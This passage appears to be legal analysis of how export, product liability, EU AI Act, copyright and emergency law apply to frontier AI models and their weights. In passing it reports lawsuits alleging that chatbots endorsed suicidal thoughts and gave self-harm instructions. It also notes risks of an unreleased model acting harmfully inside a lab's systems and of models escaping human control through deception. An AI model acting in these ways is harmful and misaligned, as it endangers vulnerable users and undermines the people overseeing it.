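The 2021 rule doesn't readily apply to frontier models either. A model that can write working attacks does help generate intrusion software, but its developer designed it for general use, not specially for that purpose. An official would have to stretch the meaning of "specially designed" to apply the rule to Claude Mythos 5.

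### Files for 3D-printed guns

The government also treated gun designs as munitions data. In 2012 Defense Distributed, a Texas group, posted files for printing plastic guns. In May 2013 the State Department warned the group that it might have exported technical data without authorisation, and the group took the files down. It sued in 2015, failed to get an early order against the government, and settled in June 2018, when the department agreed to allow the files' release. A federal court in Washington State then blocked the release. In 2020 the government issued rules that moved most such files to the Commerce Department's control, and these took full effect in May 2021. In *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas dismissed the remaining claims because the State Department no longer regulated the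 files, but left the group free to revise its claim for damages. By then the case had produced no ruling on whether the files are speech.

### Are weights speech?

A developer whom BIS stopped from posting weights would rely on *Bernstein* and *Junger*, which protected source code because people write it for other people to read. People don't read weights, so weights are closer to object code. In *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit expressly gave no opinion on object code, and it had seen no evidence that cryptographers used object code to express anything.

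A developer could try to supply such evidence for weights. Researchers publish them alongside papers so that others can repeat the tests and look for faults, and Judge Fletcher valued source code partly because it allowed such checking. The fact that people can't read weights wouldn't by itself defeat the argument, since people can't read a digital music file either, and a ban on distributing one would plainly raise a First Amendment question. Developers also make choices that resemble an editor's when they train a model to adopt a certain tone or refuse certain requests.

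Rozenshtein, the law professor who analysed the June letter, argued in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights. The strongest support for this view is that weights contain no particular message, unlike a music file, which contains a song that somebody chose to record. What a model produces depends mostly on what the user asks. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, was not prepared at that early stage to treat a chatbot's answers as speech. If that doubt is justified for answers people can read, it is stronger for the weights that produce them. Judge Nelson's point also applies more strongly to weights, because hardly anyone downloads them for the ideas they contain.

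A developer might gain little by convincing a court that a model is expression. Officials worried about hacking are concerned with what a model can do, and the court in *Karn* assumed that a file was speech and still upheld the restriction. The Supreme Court took a similar approach in January 2025, when it upheld the law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. It assumed that the First Amendment applied, used the more lenient test and gave weight to the government's judgment on national security.

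The developer's best argument is about procedure. The Ninth Circuit objected to a licence that officials could refuse for almost any reason, with no firm deadline and no review by a judge. The June 2026 letter, which set no criteria for a licence, was much the same. For the argument to succeed, a court would first have to find that weights or answers are close enough to expression. If it did, a published rule with a deadline and a right of appeal would be much easier for the government to defend. A claim that officials punished a company for its opinions doesn't depend on whether weights are speech.

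### The exception for "informational materials"

Congress has also protected some exports by statute. The Berman Amendment of 1988 bars the President from using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to block trade in "informational materials", such as books, films and news. Congress later extended it to materials in any format. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on the amendment to block parts of the first Trump administration's action against TikTok, because users' videos were probably informational materials.

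Open weights fit this exception fairly well if they count as information, because they exist before anyone asks for them. Answers from a hosted model are harder to fit, since the Treasury Department, which runs most sanctions, reads the exception to cover finished works and not services made to order. Legion LegalTech nevertheless raised the exception in its lawsuit over the June letter, and Harvard Law Review considers the argument plausible for both the models and their answers. The main obstacle, which the journal also notes, is that the exception limits IEEPA and not the export rules. Encryption controls rested on IEEPA in the 1990s, but BIS has had its own statute since 2018. The exception would therefore matter most if the government turned from export law to sanctions.

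### How far the encryption comparison goes

Encryption programs and open model weights are most alike in how they can be copied. Neither can be recalled once it is on a public server, so a control on either has to come before publication.

Frontier models are much harder to produce than encryption software. One student could write Snuffle, and competent programmers in any country could write something similar, so American controls mostly kept American products out of foreign markets. Training a frontier model takes a data centre full of advanced chips, and only a few companies can do it. Controlling the export of weights could therefore delay foreign rivals for a while, which the encryption rules had little hope of doing. Printing code in a book was a way round the encryption rules, but it is impractical for weights because a model with 100 billion of them would fill 20 million pages at 5,000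 numbers to a page.

Export controls delay others only while the controlling country keeps its lead. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes controls on abilities an adversary can't get elsewhere from controls on any sensitive ability, regardless of who else has it. Officials can defend the broader controls because an ability may spread while they wait for proof that it is new. But the encryption rules were broad controls, and they ended after foreign products had made them hard to justify. In June, Anthropic made essentially Karn's argument in its defence, saying that a Chinese open-weight model could do what Amazon had reported. Judge Richey refused to consider that argument in Karn's case, but four years later the government's own policy had moved most of the way towards it.

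Hosted access has no real counterpart in the history of encryption controls, because nobody could switch off PGP as Anthropic switched off Fable 5. But the text of the export rules gives less support to a control on access than to a control on copies. Even the special 1996 definition, the broadest the government wrote for encryption, covered downloading software or making it available for transfer, and hosted access involves neither.

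## Is a model a "product", and when has it been "placed on the market"?

When a chatbot harms someone, lawyers argue about whether it is a product, because American injury law is harder on the makers of products than on people who provide services or spread ideas. Judges settled on the word "product" long before anyone could sue over a chatbot. The EU has rewritten its definition of a product to include AI. But its AI Act borrows from product law the idea that duties begin when a company places something on the market, which fits badly when a developer uses a powerful model internally before releasing it.

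### What a claimant gains from the word

Suppose a kettle's handle snaps and the owner is scalded. In most American states the owner can recover damages from the maker by proving that the kettle was defective and that the defect caused the burn, without showing that the maker was careless. Courts adopted this rule, called strict liability, mainly in the 1960s. They reasoned that makers can find defects more easily than customers can and can spread the cost of injuries across all buyers. Shops and the suppliers of faulty parts can be liable too.

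A client who loses money through an accountant's bad advice has to prove negligence, meaning that the accountant failed to take reasonable care. Judges have been even more reluctant to apply strict liability to ideas. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit refused to treat an encyclopedia of mushrooms as a product, although two readers who relied on it ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court accepted that aeronautical charts are products, because pilots use them as instruments, and suggested in passing that software which fails to do its job might be a product too. Other federal courts rejected strict liability claims over a violent video game and *Dungeons & Dragons*.

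Most evidence that a frontier model's developer was careless is inside the company, in its test results and internal messages, so a claimant would much rather prove that the model was defective. The advantage is limited because complaints about chatbots are nearly always about design, and in many states a claimant who challenges a design has to show that a safer one was feasible, which comes close to proving negligence.

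### How judges classed apps and social media

The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, publishes summaries of injury law that state courts often follow. The section on strict liability in its 1965 summary doesn't define "product" but gives examples such as a car, a water heater and a chair. The 1998 version defines a product as tangible property, then adds that other things, such as electricity, can qualify if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. Claims against software companies mostly rely on that addition, with mixed results.

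| Case | What the claim was about | How the court classed it |
|---|---|---|
| *Brookes v. Lyft* (Florida state court, 2022) | An app that allegedly distracted a driver, who hit the claimant | A product, because the claim arose from a defect in the app and not from ideas in it |
| *Jacobs v. Meta* (California state court, 2023) | Facebook as a platform | "more akin to a service than a product" |
| Social media addiction cases (California federal court, 2023) | Particular features of several platforms | "analogizable to tangible personal property" |
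| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (Florida federal court, 2025) | A chatbot app | "a product for the purposes of Plaintiff's product liability claims", so far as they concern the app's design |
| *K.G.M. v. Meta* (California state court, 2026) | Features of Meta's platforms and YouTube | The court declined to extend product liability to them |

The judges who accepted such claims separated how a program works from what it conveys. That is fairly easy for a ride-hailing app but much harder for a chatbot, because everything a chatbot does consists of producing words.

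### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after a long attachment to a Character.AI chatbot with an invented personality. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. Character.AI argued, among other things, that strict liability didn't apply because a chatbot is software rather than a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

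In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about content such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. The design claims were that the app didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and had characters that imitated human mannerisms. She also reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged design defects.

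That last step matters because almost any harmful answer can be traced to some design choice, such as which filters the developer installed. A defence lawyer would say that it lets plaintiffs relabel a claim about words as a claim about design. Garcia's side can answer that a missing age check is a fault in the app regardless of its output, just as a missing guard is a fault in a saw. The judge was deciding only whether the claims could go forward if the allegations were true, and the parties settled in January 2026, so neither a jury nor an appeal court tested her reasoning.

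She also classed the app as a product, not the model inside it. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement from Garcia's lawyers, described the core issue as whether the language model itself is a defective product, but the ruling on products doesn't go that far. The model matters more in the part about Google. Garcia alleged that the model was invented and first built at Google, and that Google supplied the cloud computing and chips without which the app could not run. Conway held that this was enough, if true, to treat Google as the maker of a component that it had helped to build into the finished app. Most frontier developers supply models to other companies' apps, so this may be the more important holding for them. But Conway also thought that Google would not have supplied a component merely by publishing technology that Character Technologies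 then imitated. Whether posting a model's weights counts as supplying a component is still open.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls the ruling's treatment of the First Amendment cursory. The judge had declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's answers are speech. The law professor Eric Goldman is more worried about the consequences. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he predicted that the ruling would bring more suits, and that either early wins might turn out to be false hope or plaintiffs' lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry".

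### The lawsuits of 2026

He was right that more suits would come. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court grouped twelve cases against OpenAI for joint handling. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) titles the proceeding "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but that title describes the plaintiffs' claims, and a judge can group cases without deciding whether ChatGPT is a product.

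A federal ruling that April was also procedural. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, blames ChatGPT for his suicide, while a state case concerns his mother's death. Judge Seeborg refused to pause the federal case because he had "substantial doubt" that the state proceedings would resolve everything in it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Both suits allege strict liability and negligence, so the families would still have a negligence claim if a court decided that ChatGPT is a service.

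That caution looks wise after *K.G.M. v. Meta*. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, although the court had declined to extend product liability to social media. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California should now extend it, as it modernised consumer protection a century ago. The verdict can also support leaving the law as it is, since the claimant won without product liability.

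Some disputes don't depend on whether a model is a "product". In a Florida suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A victim's widow has replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In October, eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that large passages of the suits are identical. The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't, a claim that doesn't depend on ChatGPT being a product, because a company can also mislead customers about a service.

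### The EU rewrites the definition

European law began in much the same place. A 1985 directive made producers strictly liable for defective products but defined products as movable things and electricity, so lawyers argued for decades about whether software counted. The new Product Liability Directive explicitly includes software in its definition. According to its preamble, an AI system is covered whether customers install it or use it over the internet, so hosted access doesn't cause the difficulty it does in export law. The preamble also treats the system's provider as a manufacturer.

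The preamble also keeps the old distinction between things and ideas by providing that information is not a product and that the contents of an e-book or a media file fall outside the directive. A defendant sued over a file of weights alone could argue that the file is only information. That argument would be weak once a company has built the weights into a chatbot, because the chatbot is plainly an AI system and the makers of defective components are also liable.

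For people harmed by AI, the directive's rules on proof may be as valuable as its definition of a product. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a court can presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. Courts must also be able to order companies to present evidence in an understandable form. The directive covers medically recognised psychological injury, which is what many of the American chatbot suits are about. A manufacturer can be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates for as long as it controls the software (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026), and the provider of a hosted model controls it all the time.

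Manufacturers can still escape liability if they prove that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect. This defence could matter a great deal for frontier models, because developers regularly discover new abilities and faults in a model after releasing it. But they would have to prove that nobody could have found the fault, not just that they hadn't. Member states may depart from this defence. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it and Germany will keep it, so the same faulty answer could make a developer liable in Finland but not in Germany.

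### Five days before the deadline

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, which a corrigendum changed from 9 December. Earlier products stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification after that date can bring them under the new ones. This matters for AI models because companies change them often.

An EU directive generally needs national legislation before private people can rely on it against a company. In August, Reed Smith counted three member states that had finished implementing the new product liability directive (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five, including Spain and Portugal, with no known progress. Germany's Bundestag then scheduled a vote for 8 October (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the law passed that week, according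 to the coalition press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The German rules cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). In Austria, the consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but the government had still not sent parliament a bill by 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

If a country is late in putting the directive into national law, its judges must read the existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording allows. Austrian law defines a product as a movable physical thing, so an Austrian judge could soon be asked to decide whether software is a product, as Judge Conway was in Florida, even though the directive already defines it as one.

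### Who is a "provider", and what is a "market"?

Unlike the directive, the AI Act imposes duties before anyone is hurt, but it took its basic vocabulary from EU product safety law. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. "Placing on the market" means making it available on the EU market for the first time. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.

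This works well for kettles, because the first sale is easy to date and the kettle doesn't change afterwards. Recital 97, a paragraph of the Act's preamble, adapts the phrase to models. It lists several ways to place a model on the market, including software libraries, direct downloads and programming interfaces, so a model can be placed on the market without customers receiving its weights. Under the recital, a model also counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and makes that system available, even if the developer never offers the model separately.

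Companies also often modify models after their first sale, which raises the question of when a modifier becomes a provider itself. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the new version if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. Fine-tuning usually takes far less than that, so a hospital that adapts an open-weight model to its own paperwork is not subject to the model rules, which seems right. Neither is a hobbyist who removes a model's refusals and reposts it, because that also takes little computation. The threshold is predictable because computation is easy to measure, but computation is a poor guide to how dangerous a change is. The liability directive uses a looser test that fits this case better. It treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the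 original maker's control, and then supplies it in the course of business, as its manufacturer.

### Six months inside the laboratory

The harder cases arise before the first sale. A laboratory with offices in San Francisco and Dublin might finish training a new model in January, connect it to coding tools and give it to researchers in both offices, who use it to design experiments and write software. It might then start selling access in July. OpenAI similarly had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives more recent cases and cites a finding by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones in early 2026.

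On one reading, the laboratory's duties began in January. The model together with its coding tools is an AI system. The Act applies to providers who put systems "into service", which includes supplying them for the provider's own use in the EU, as the laboratory did in Dublin. Under recital 97, a developer that builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service is treated as having placed the model on the market. If the model is powerful enough to fall under the Act's rules on systemic risk, the laboratory would therefore have had to evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents from the first day in Dublin. Pistillo finds this reading more persuasive than one under which any use in a company's own business counts as placing on the market. That second reading would leave almost no difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service".

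On the other reading, the duties began in July. The Act applies to systems placed on the market or put into service, but for models it mentions only placing on the market, and no customer had received anything until July. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 repeats this exclusion and adds that the duties should not apply to a developer's own model used for purely internal processes, if these aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines do list internal use as an example of placing on the market, but only if it is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects people's rights.

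The definition doesn't settle the matter, because its exclusion ends when the model is placed on the market, and the dispute is about when that happens. Much depends on what the researchers were doing with the model. If they only tested it and studied its behaviour, July is the better answer. July is harder to defend if the model was writing code for the company's paid services or helping to train its next commercial model. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve, which runs on Google's Gemini models, has improved the training of those models. A court would have to decide whether work like that is "essential" for providing a product or merely useful.

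A separate exemption, for systems built solely for scientific research, wouldn't help this laboratory, since it always meant to sell the model. Pistillo tries to define that exemption by analogy with the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, which distinguishes science from product development by purpose and scale. REACH limits the scientific category to less than a tonne of a substance a year, under controlled conditions. By analogy, training a small model to deceive in order to study deception would be science, while a project to use the company's chips more efficiently would not. Pistillo admits that scale is a doubtful test, because the Large Hadron Collider is huge and plainly science. Research on making models safe also often ends up improving products.

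The example depends on the Dublin office. If the laboratory kept the model in San Francisco until July and sent none of its output to Europe, even the first reading would give the EU little authority over the model during those six months.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Developers can sign the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its chapter on safety and security lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Signatories agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to continue developing or using the model only if they judge the risks acceptable. They also report to the AI Office on how they have used the model, including to build, oversee or evaluate other models.

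If the laboratory in the example had signed the Code, it would have had to assess the risks while its researchers were using the model from January to June, and disclose that use in its report. This improves on the second reading. But the report is due at release, when the six months are over, and companies can decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025. The Code is also based on the Act, so it is doubtful whether it covers a model that a company never releases. A laboratory could keep its strongest model permanently in-house, use it to train a weaker one, and sell only the weaker one.

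### Risks that come before a sale

Product law focuses on the first sale because that is normally when a product, such as a kettle, begins to endanger strangers. For a frontier model, some of the worst risks are at least as great before release. Thieves can steal the weights, and they gain most from a model that nobody else has. An employee can misuse a version that doesn't yet have the safeguards used for public release. The model itself may take harmful actions while it has access to the company's code and computers. Pistillo focuses on another risk, that models designing and training their successors could speed up progress so much that people can no longer understand or audit the results. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, has called the decision to let AI systems train themselves "the ultimate risk".

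Pistillo also points out an odd result of the second reading. The Act would cover a modest system that a company built for its own staff, because putting a system into service is enough, but it would not cover the most capable models inside the same company.

There are good reasons to hesitate before reading the Act more widely. Researchers have to run a model to find out whether it is dangerous, and duties that began with the first run could slow down the tests that regulators want, or push the work out of Europe. The EU legislature also chose different verbs for systems and for models, and companies are entitled to rely on that choice. Other laws can still apply to a model that the Act does not cover. If an unreleased model broke into a hospital's network, the hospital could sue for negligence. In Europe, patients injured as a result might also have a claim under the new liability directive,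 which compensates people, not organisations, and covers products that a business has put into service without selling them. However, such claims can be made only after the damage has happened.

California's 2025 statute, SB 53, expressly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from "internal use" of their models.

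## Do model weights contain a "copy" of the works they were trained on?

Copyright lets authors decide who may copy their work. An AI developer copies books, songs and photographs when it downloads them and feeds them into a training run. A court can rule on those copies without deciding whether the finished weights are also a copy. If they are, anyone who hosts, sells or downloads the model is handling a copy, wherever the training took place.

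On 4 November 2025 the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. On 11 November a regional court in Munich held that two of OpenAI's language models contained reproductions of song lyrics.

### How a song can be in a file of numbers

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word, picking one and repeating. Training adjusts the weights so that the words that actually came next in the training text become more probable. A text that appears once barely changes the weights, because millions of other texts change them in other directions. A famous lyric appears on hundreds of websites, and each appearance shifts the weights the same way. Eventually, given the first line, the model assigns nearly all the probability to the real second line, and so on to the last. The model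 can then recite the song, though nobody could find it by searching the file, since its effect is spread over a huge number of weights that also affect other outputs. Researchers call this memorisation, and engineers try to avoid it because a model that recites its training data tends to do worse on anything new.

The usual test is to ask the model for the text and compare its answer with the original. If the tester pastes in half the song or lets the chatbot search the web, a correct answer is weak evidence about what the weights contain. The prompts in the Munich case were simple. According to lecture slides by the law professor Förster (2026), someone who told the chatbot it was an expert on lyrics and asked for those of a particular song received an identical or nearly identical text.

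Such a result is convincing because of its length. A model with an even chance of getting each word right would produce a 200-word lyric without a mistake about once in 10⁶⁰ attempts. With a 99.9% chance per word, it would succeed about four times in five. If a model recites the full lyric in response to a short question, it must therefore have learned those particular words in training.

### London: an infringing copy has to be a copy

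The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the British company behind Stable Diffusion, in 2023, alleging that it had scraped millions of Getty's photographs. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped most of its copyright case because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom and Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed images. The court therefore never decided whether training on copyright works without a licence is infringement, as the University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) points out.

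Getty's remaining argument was about imports. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 forbids people to import or distribute an article that they have reason to believe is an "infringing copy". An imported article counts as one if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the weights met this test because Stability had made them by repeatedly copying photographs, whether or not the weights contained any of those photographs.

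Stability replied that an article has to be a physical object, and a downloaded file is not one. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), in the High Court of England and Wales. British judges treat most statutes as "always speaking", so a provision can cover later inventions of the same kind as those Parliament had in mind. She thought cloud storage did the job that floppy disks did in 1988, and that a narrower reading would leave authors unprotected whenever people make and trade copies electronically.

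She refused to stretch "infringing copy" in the same way. In her view, an article can be an infringing copy only if it has contained a copy at some point, however briefly. She drew on a 2004 case in which a memory chip was an infringing copy for the fraction of a second that it held Sony's data. The weights had never held a photograph. Stability's technical expert compared one training dataset, which had more than five billion images and took up about 220 terabytes, with an early version of the weights, which took up 3.44 gigabytes, or less than one byte per image.

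That comparison shows that the weights can't hold every image, but they could still hold a few. The experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical versions of some training images. But Getty didn't claim that its photographs were among them, and the judge had no evidence that they were. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) observed that Getty could have argued that the weights "effectively" store its works as patterns and statistics, and did not know why Getty hadn't.

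Getty's reading of the text has force, because the definition of an infringing copy depends on how somebody made the article and doesn't mention what is in it. Getty also warned that companies could infringe abroad and import the results. The judge answered that a defined phrase keeps some of the ordinary meaning of its words, so an infringing copy must be a copy, and that Parliament can't have meant to stop imports of anything else. But in December 2025 she let Getty appeal, writing in the High Court of England and Wales' *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) that "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" on the question.

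Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The law firm Mills & Reeve expected two main issues: whether an infringing copy has to be an actual copy, and whether the trial judge was right that Stable Diffusion contained none. Taylor Wessing (2026) thought the appeal judges might reach the same result as the trial judge for different reasons, particularly if they consult the parliamentary debates, which Stability cited to argue that an article must be tangible. If Getty wins on the law, much of the rest of its case is already established, because the trial judge also found that British users had downloaded the models, perhaps millions of times, and that Stability knew enough to be liable.

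### Munich: probabilities can be a reproduction

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over lyrics including those of "Atemlos" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". Section 16 of the German Copyright Act uses the word *Vervielfältigung* (reproduction), which the judges read together with a 2001 EU directive that covers reproduction by any means and in any form. German law also requires the work to be fixed in a physical form that lets people perceive it, directly or indirectly.

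OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular texts but reflect what they learned from all their training data, and that users are responsible for the output because they write the prompts. The judges compared the original lyrics with the chatbot's answers and concluded that the lyrics were in GPT-4 and GPT-4o. PwC's *LG München* summarises their reasons: the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, and it made no difference that the model fixed them only as probability values. According to the headnotes of LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a memorised text meets the legal test because it is physically fixed and people can perceive it indirectly. A music CD meets the test in the same way, since people need a player to hear it.

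The judges treated the lyrics in the weights and the lyrics in the answers as separate infringements, as CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* explains. A filter that stops the chatbot from reciting the lyrics would therefore prevent only the infringement in the answers. EU law lets developers copy works to analyse them for patterns, unless the owner has objected. But the court applied that exception only to the copies OpenAI made while preparing its training data, not to the training itself, according to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025).

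Critics can fairly object that being able to recover a text is not the same as storing it. People compress a document so that it can be restored exactly, whereas a model reproduces memorised lyrics only for some prompts, sometimes with mistakes, and its developer never wanted the model to memorise them. The best answer is that a copy need not be intentional, and that a person who can get a whole song with one plain question has the song for practical purposes. This answer is weaker if a text emerges only after elaborate prompting.

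The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* records that OpenAI has appealed to the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and the appeal was still open on 31 July 2026. On that day Regional Court Munich I ruled largely in GEMA's favour against Suno, which makes an AI music generator, over six songs including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". *KI-Urteil* (2026), on the music site laut.de, reported that Suno had admitted using "Forever Young" during development. The order in LG München I (2026) forbids Suno to copy the songs to train a music model, even in the United States, and each breach can cost it up to €250,000. In London, by contrast, Getty's claim about training had ended because the training took place abroad. The Suno ruling is not final either.

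The EU's Court of Justice, whose interpretations bind German judges, is considering a case about Google's Gemini. An adviser to the court has suggested that Google could be liable for answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The judges could decide whether Google is liable for those answers without ruling on whether the model's weights contain copies.

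### How far the two rulings conflict

Getty conceded that the model's weights did not store copies of its images, whereas GEMA proved that the models in its case had memorised song lyrics. English law defines copying to include storing a work "in any medium by electronic means", so a photographer who could get her own picture out of the weights with a simple prompt might win in London with much the same argument as GEMA's. The Munich ruling is also narrower than the headlines suggested, because it covers only the lyrics that GEMA showed the models had memorised.

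The courts differ on what counts as storing a work. Judge Smith treated weights as the product of learned patterns, and therefore not as a store of works. The Munich judges held that a pattern precise enough to reproduce a work is a way of storing it. The Munich view seems to fit better with what a memorising model can do, but it makes the legal status of a weights file depend on tests that the developer may not have run.

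### The piano roll

The US Supreme Court faced a similar question about player pianos, which play tunes from rolls of paper with holes punched in them. By 1902 manufacturers were producing over a million rolls a year in the United States, mostly without paying composers. In *White-Smith Music Publishing Co. v. Apollo Co.* (1908), a music publisher sued a company for selling rolls of two of the publisher's songs, and the Court ruled for the company. Justice Day defined a copy of music as a written or printed record of it "in intelligible notation", and even people who made rolls for a living couldn't read them as music. He treated the roll as part of a machine and left it to Congress to fix any unfairness. Justice Holmes accepted the result because of earlier decisions, but thought anything that mechanically reproduces a piece of music ought to count as a copy.

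Congress was already working on a new copyright law, which helped it act just over a year later, in March 1909. It gave composers a new right over mechanical reproduction rather than declaring rolls to be copies. Because members feared that one large roll maker was buying up exclusive rights, they also let anyone make rolls of a song for two cents each once its owner had licensed it. In 1976 Congress redefined copies to include objects from which people can perceive a work with the help of a machine.

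Nobody can read lyrics in a model's weights, so Apollo's defence would have helped an AI developer under the old law, but the 1976 definition of a copy removed that defence. Weights still differ from piano rolls in an important way, because a roll maker punched the holes for one song on purpose, while a model picks up a few songs by accident among everything else it learns. American judges have reacted differently to claims about weights. In 2023, a judge in California called it nonsensical to treat Meta's Llama model as itself an infringing adaptation of the books in its training data. In 2024, another judge let artists pursue a claim that Stable Diffusion contained their works.

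### What a court could order

Copyright law offers remedies that most laws applied to AI lack. An American judge can order the destruction of infringing copies and of the masters, plates and other articles used to make them, so weights could be destroyed even if they aren't copies themselves. German law provides for destruction and recall unless these would be disproportionate. The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany, but it did not order destruction or recall.

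Safety officials might want the power to have a model destroyed, but lawmakers created it for authors, so a songwriter can invoke it but a hospital that fears a cyberattack can't. The power depends on what a model has memorised, which has little to do with how dangerous the model is. It could be used against a weak model that recites pop songs, but not against a strong hacking model trained on licensed data. The parties can also settle for money and leave the model in use, and judges would hesitate to destroy a model with millions of users over a handful of songs.

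The lawsuits are also slow. By December 2025, Stability had retired every version that Getty had sued over, but that didn't remove the copies on other people's computers. Copyright claims may do more good before a model is released, by giving developers a reason to remove duplicates from their training data and check what training material the model can reproduce. These precautions also make the model less likely to reveal people's private details.

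The two courts' approaches also favour hosted access over open weights. Judge Smith found that even if Getty were right about the law, running a service from servers abroad would not bring a copy into the UK. Taylor Wessing noted in 2026 that Stability could use this to avoid the effect of a Getty win. A company that lets people download its weights could not avoid it this way. Hosted models are easier to withdraw but harder for outsiders to test, and the copyright judges had no reason to consider either effect.

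Until higher courts settle the matter, the same weights file could be lawful to distribute in London and an unlawful reproduction in Munich. An export official could also class it as technology, and a court hearing an injury case could treat it as a component of a product. A hosted provider can manage the copyright risk by keeping its weights off German servers, but its chatbot would still infringe in Munich if it recited the lyrics of "Männer" to someone there.

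## Can emergency and procurement laws be applied to an AI developer?

Emergency and procurement laws give the government powers as the organiser of wartime industry and as a customer. In 2023 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to make developers report on their most powerful models. In 2026 the Trump administration threatened to use the same Act against Anthropic, then used two anti-sabotage statutes to exclude the company from military work.

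### Safety reports under a wartime statute

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 so that the president could steer factories towards military needs. It has since widened the Act's definition of "national defense" to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Title I lets the president make a company accept a government contract and fill it ahead of other orders. President Trump invoked the Act in March 2020 to get ventilators from General Motors. A separate provision, Section 705, lets the president demand information from companies.

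President Biden relied on the Act in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. Under the order, the Commerce Department had to collect reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or intended to. Companies had to report their current and planned training runs, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

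Export law already used the term "dual-use", but the order gave it a new definition. It covered models that were trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, had at least tens of billions of parameters and worked in many contexts. The model also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. The order's examples were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. Adding safeguards didn't take a model outside the definition.

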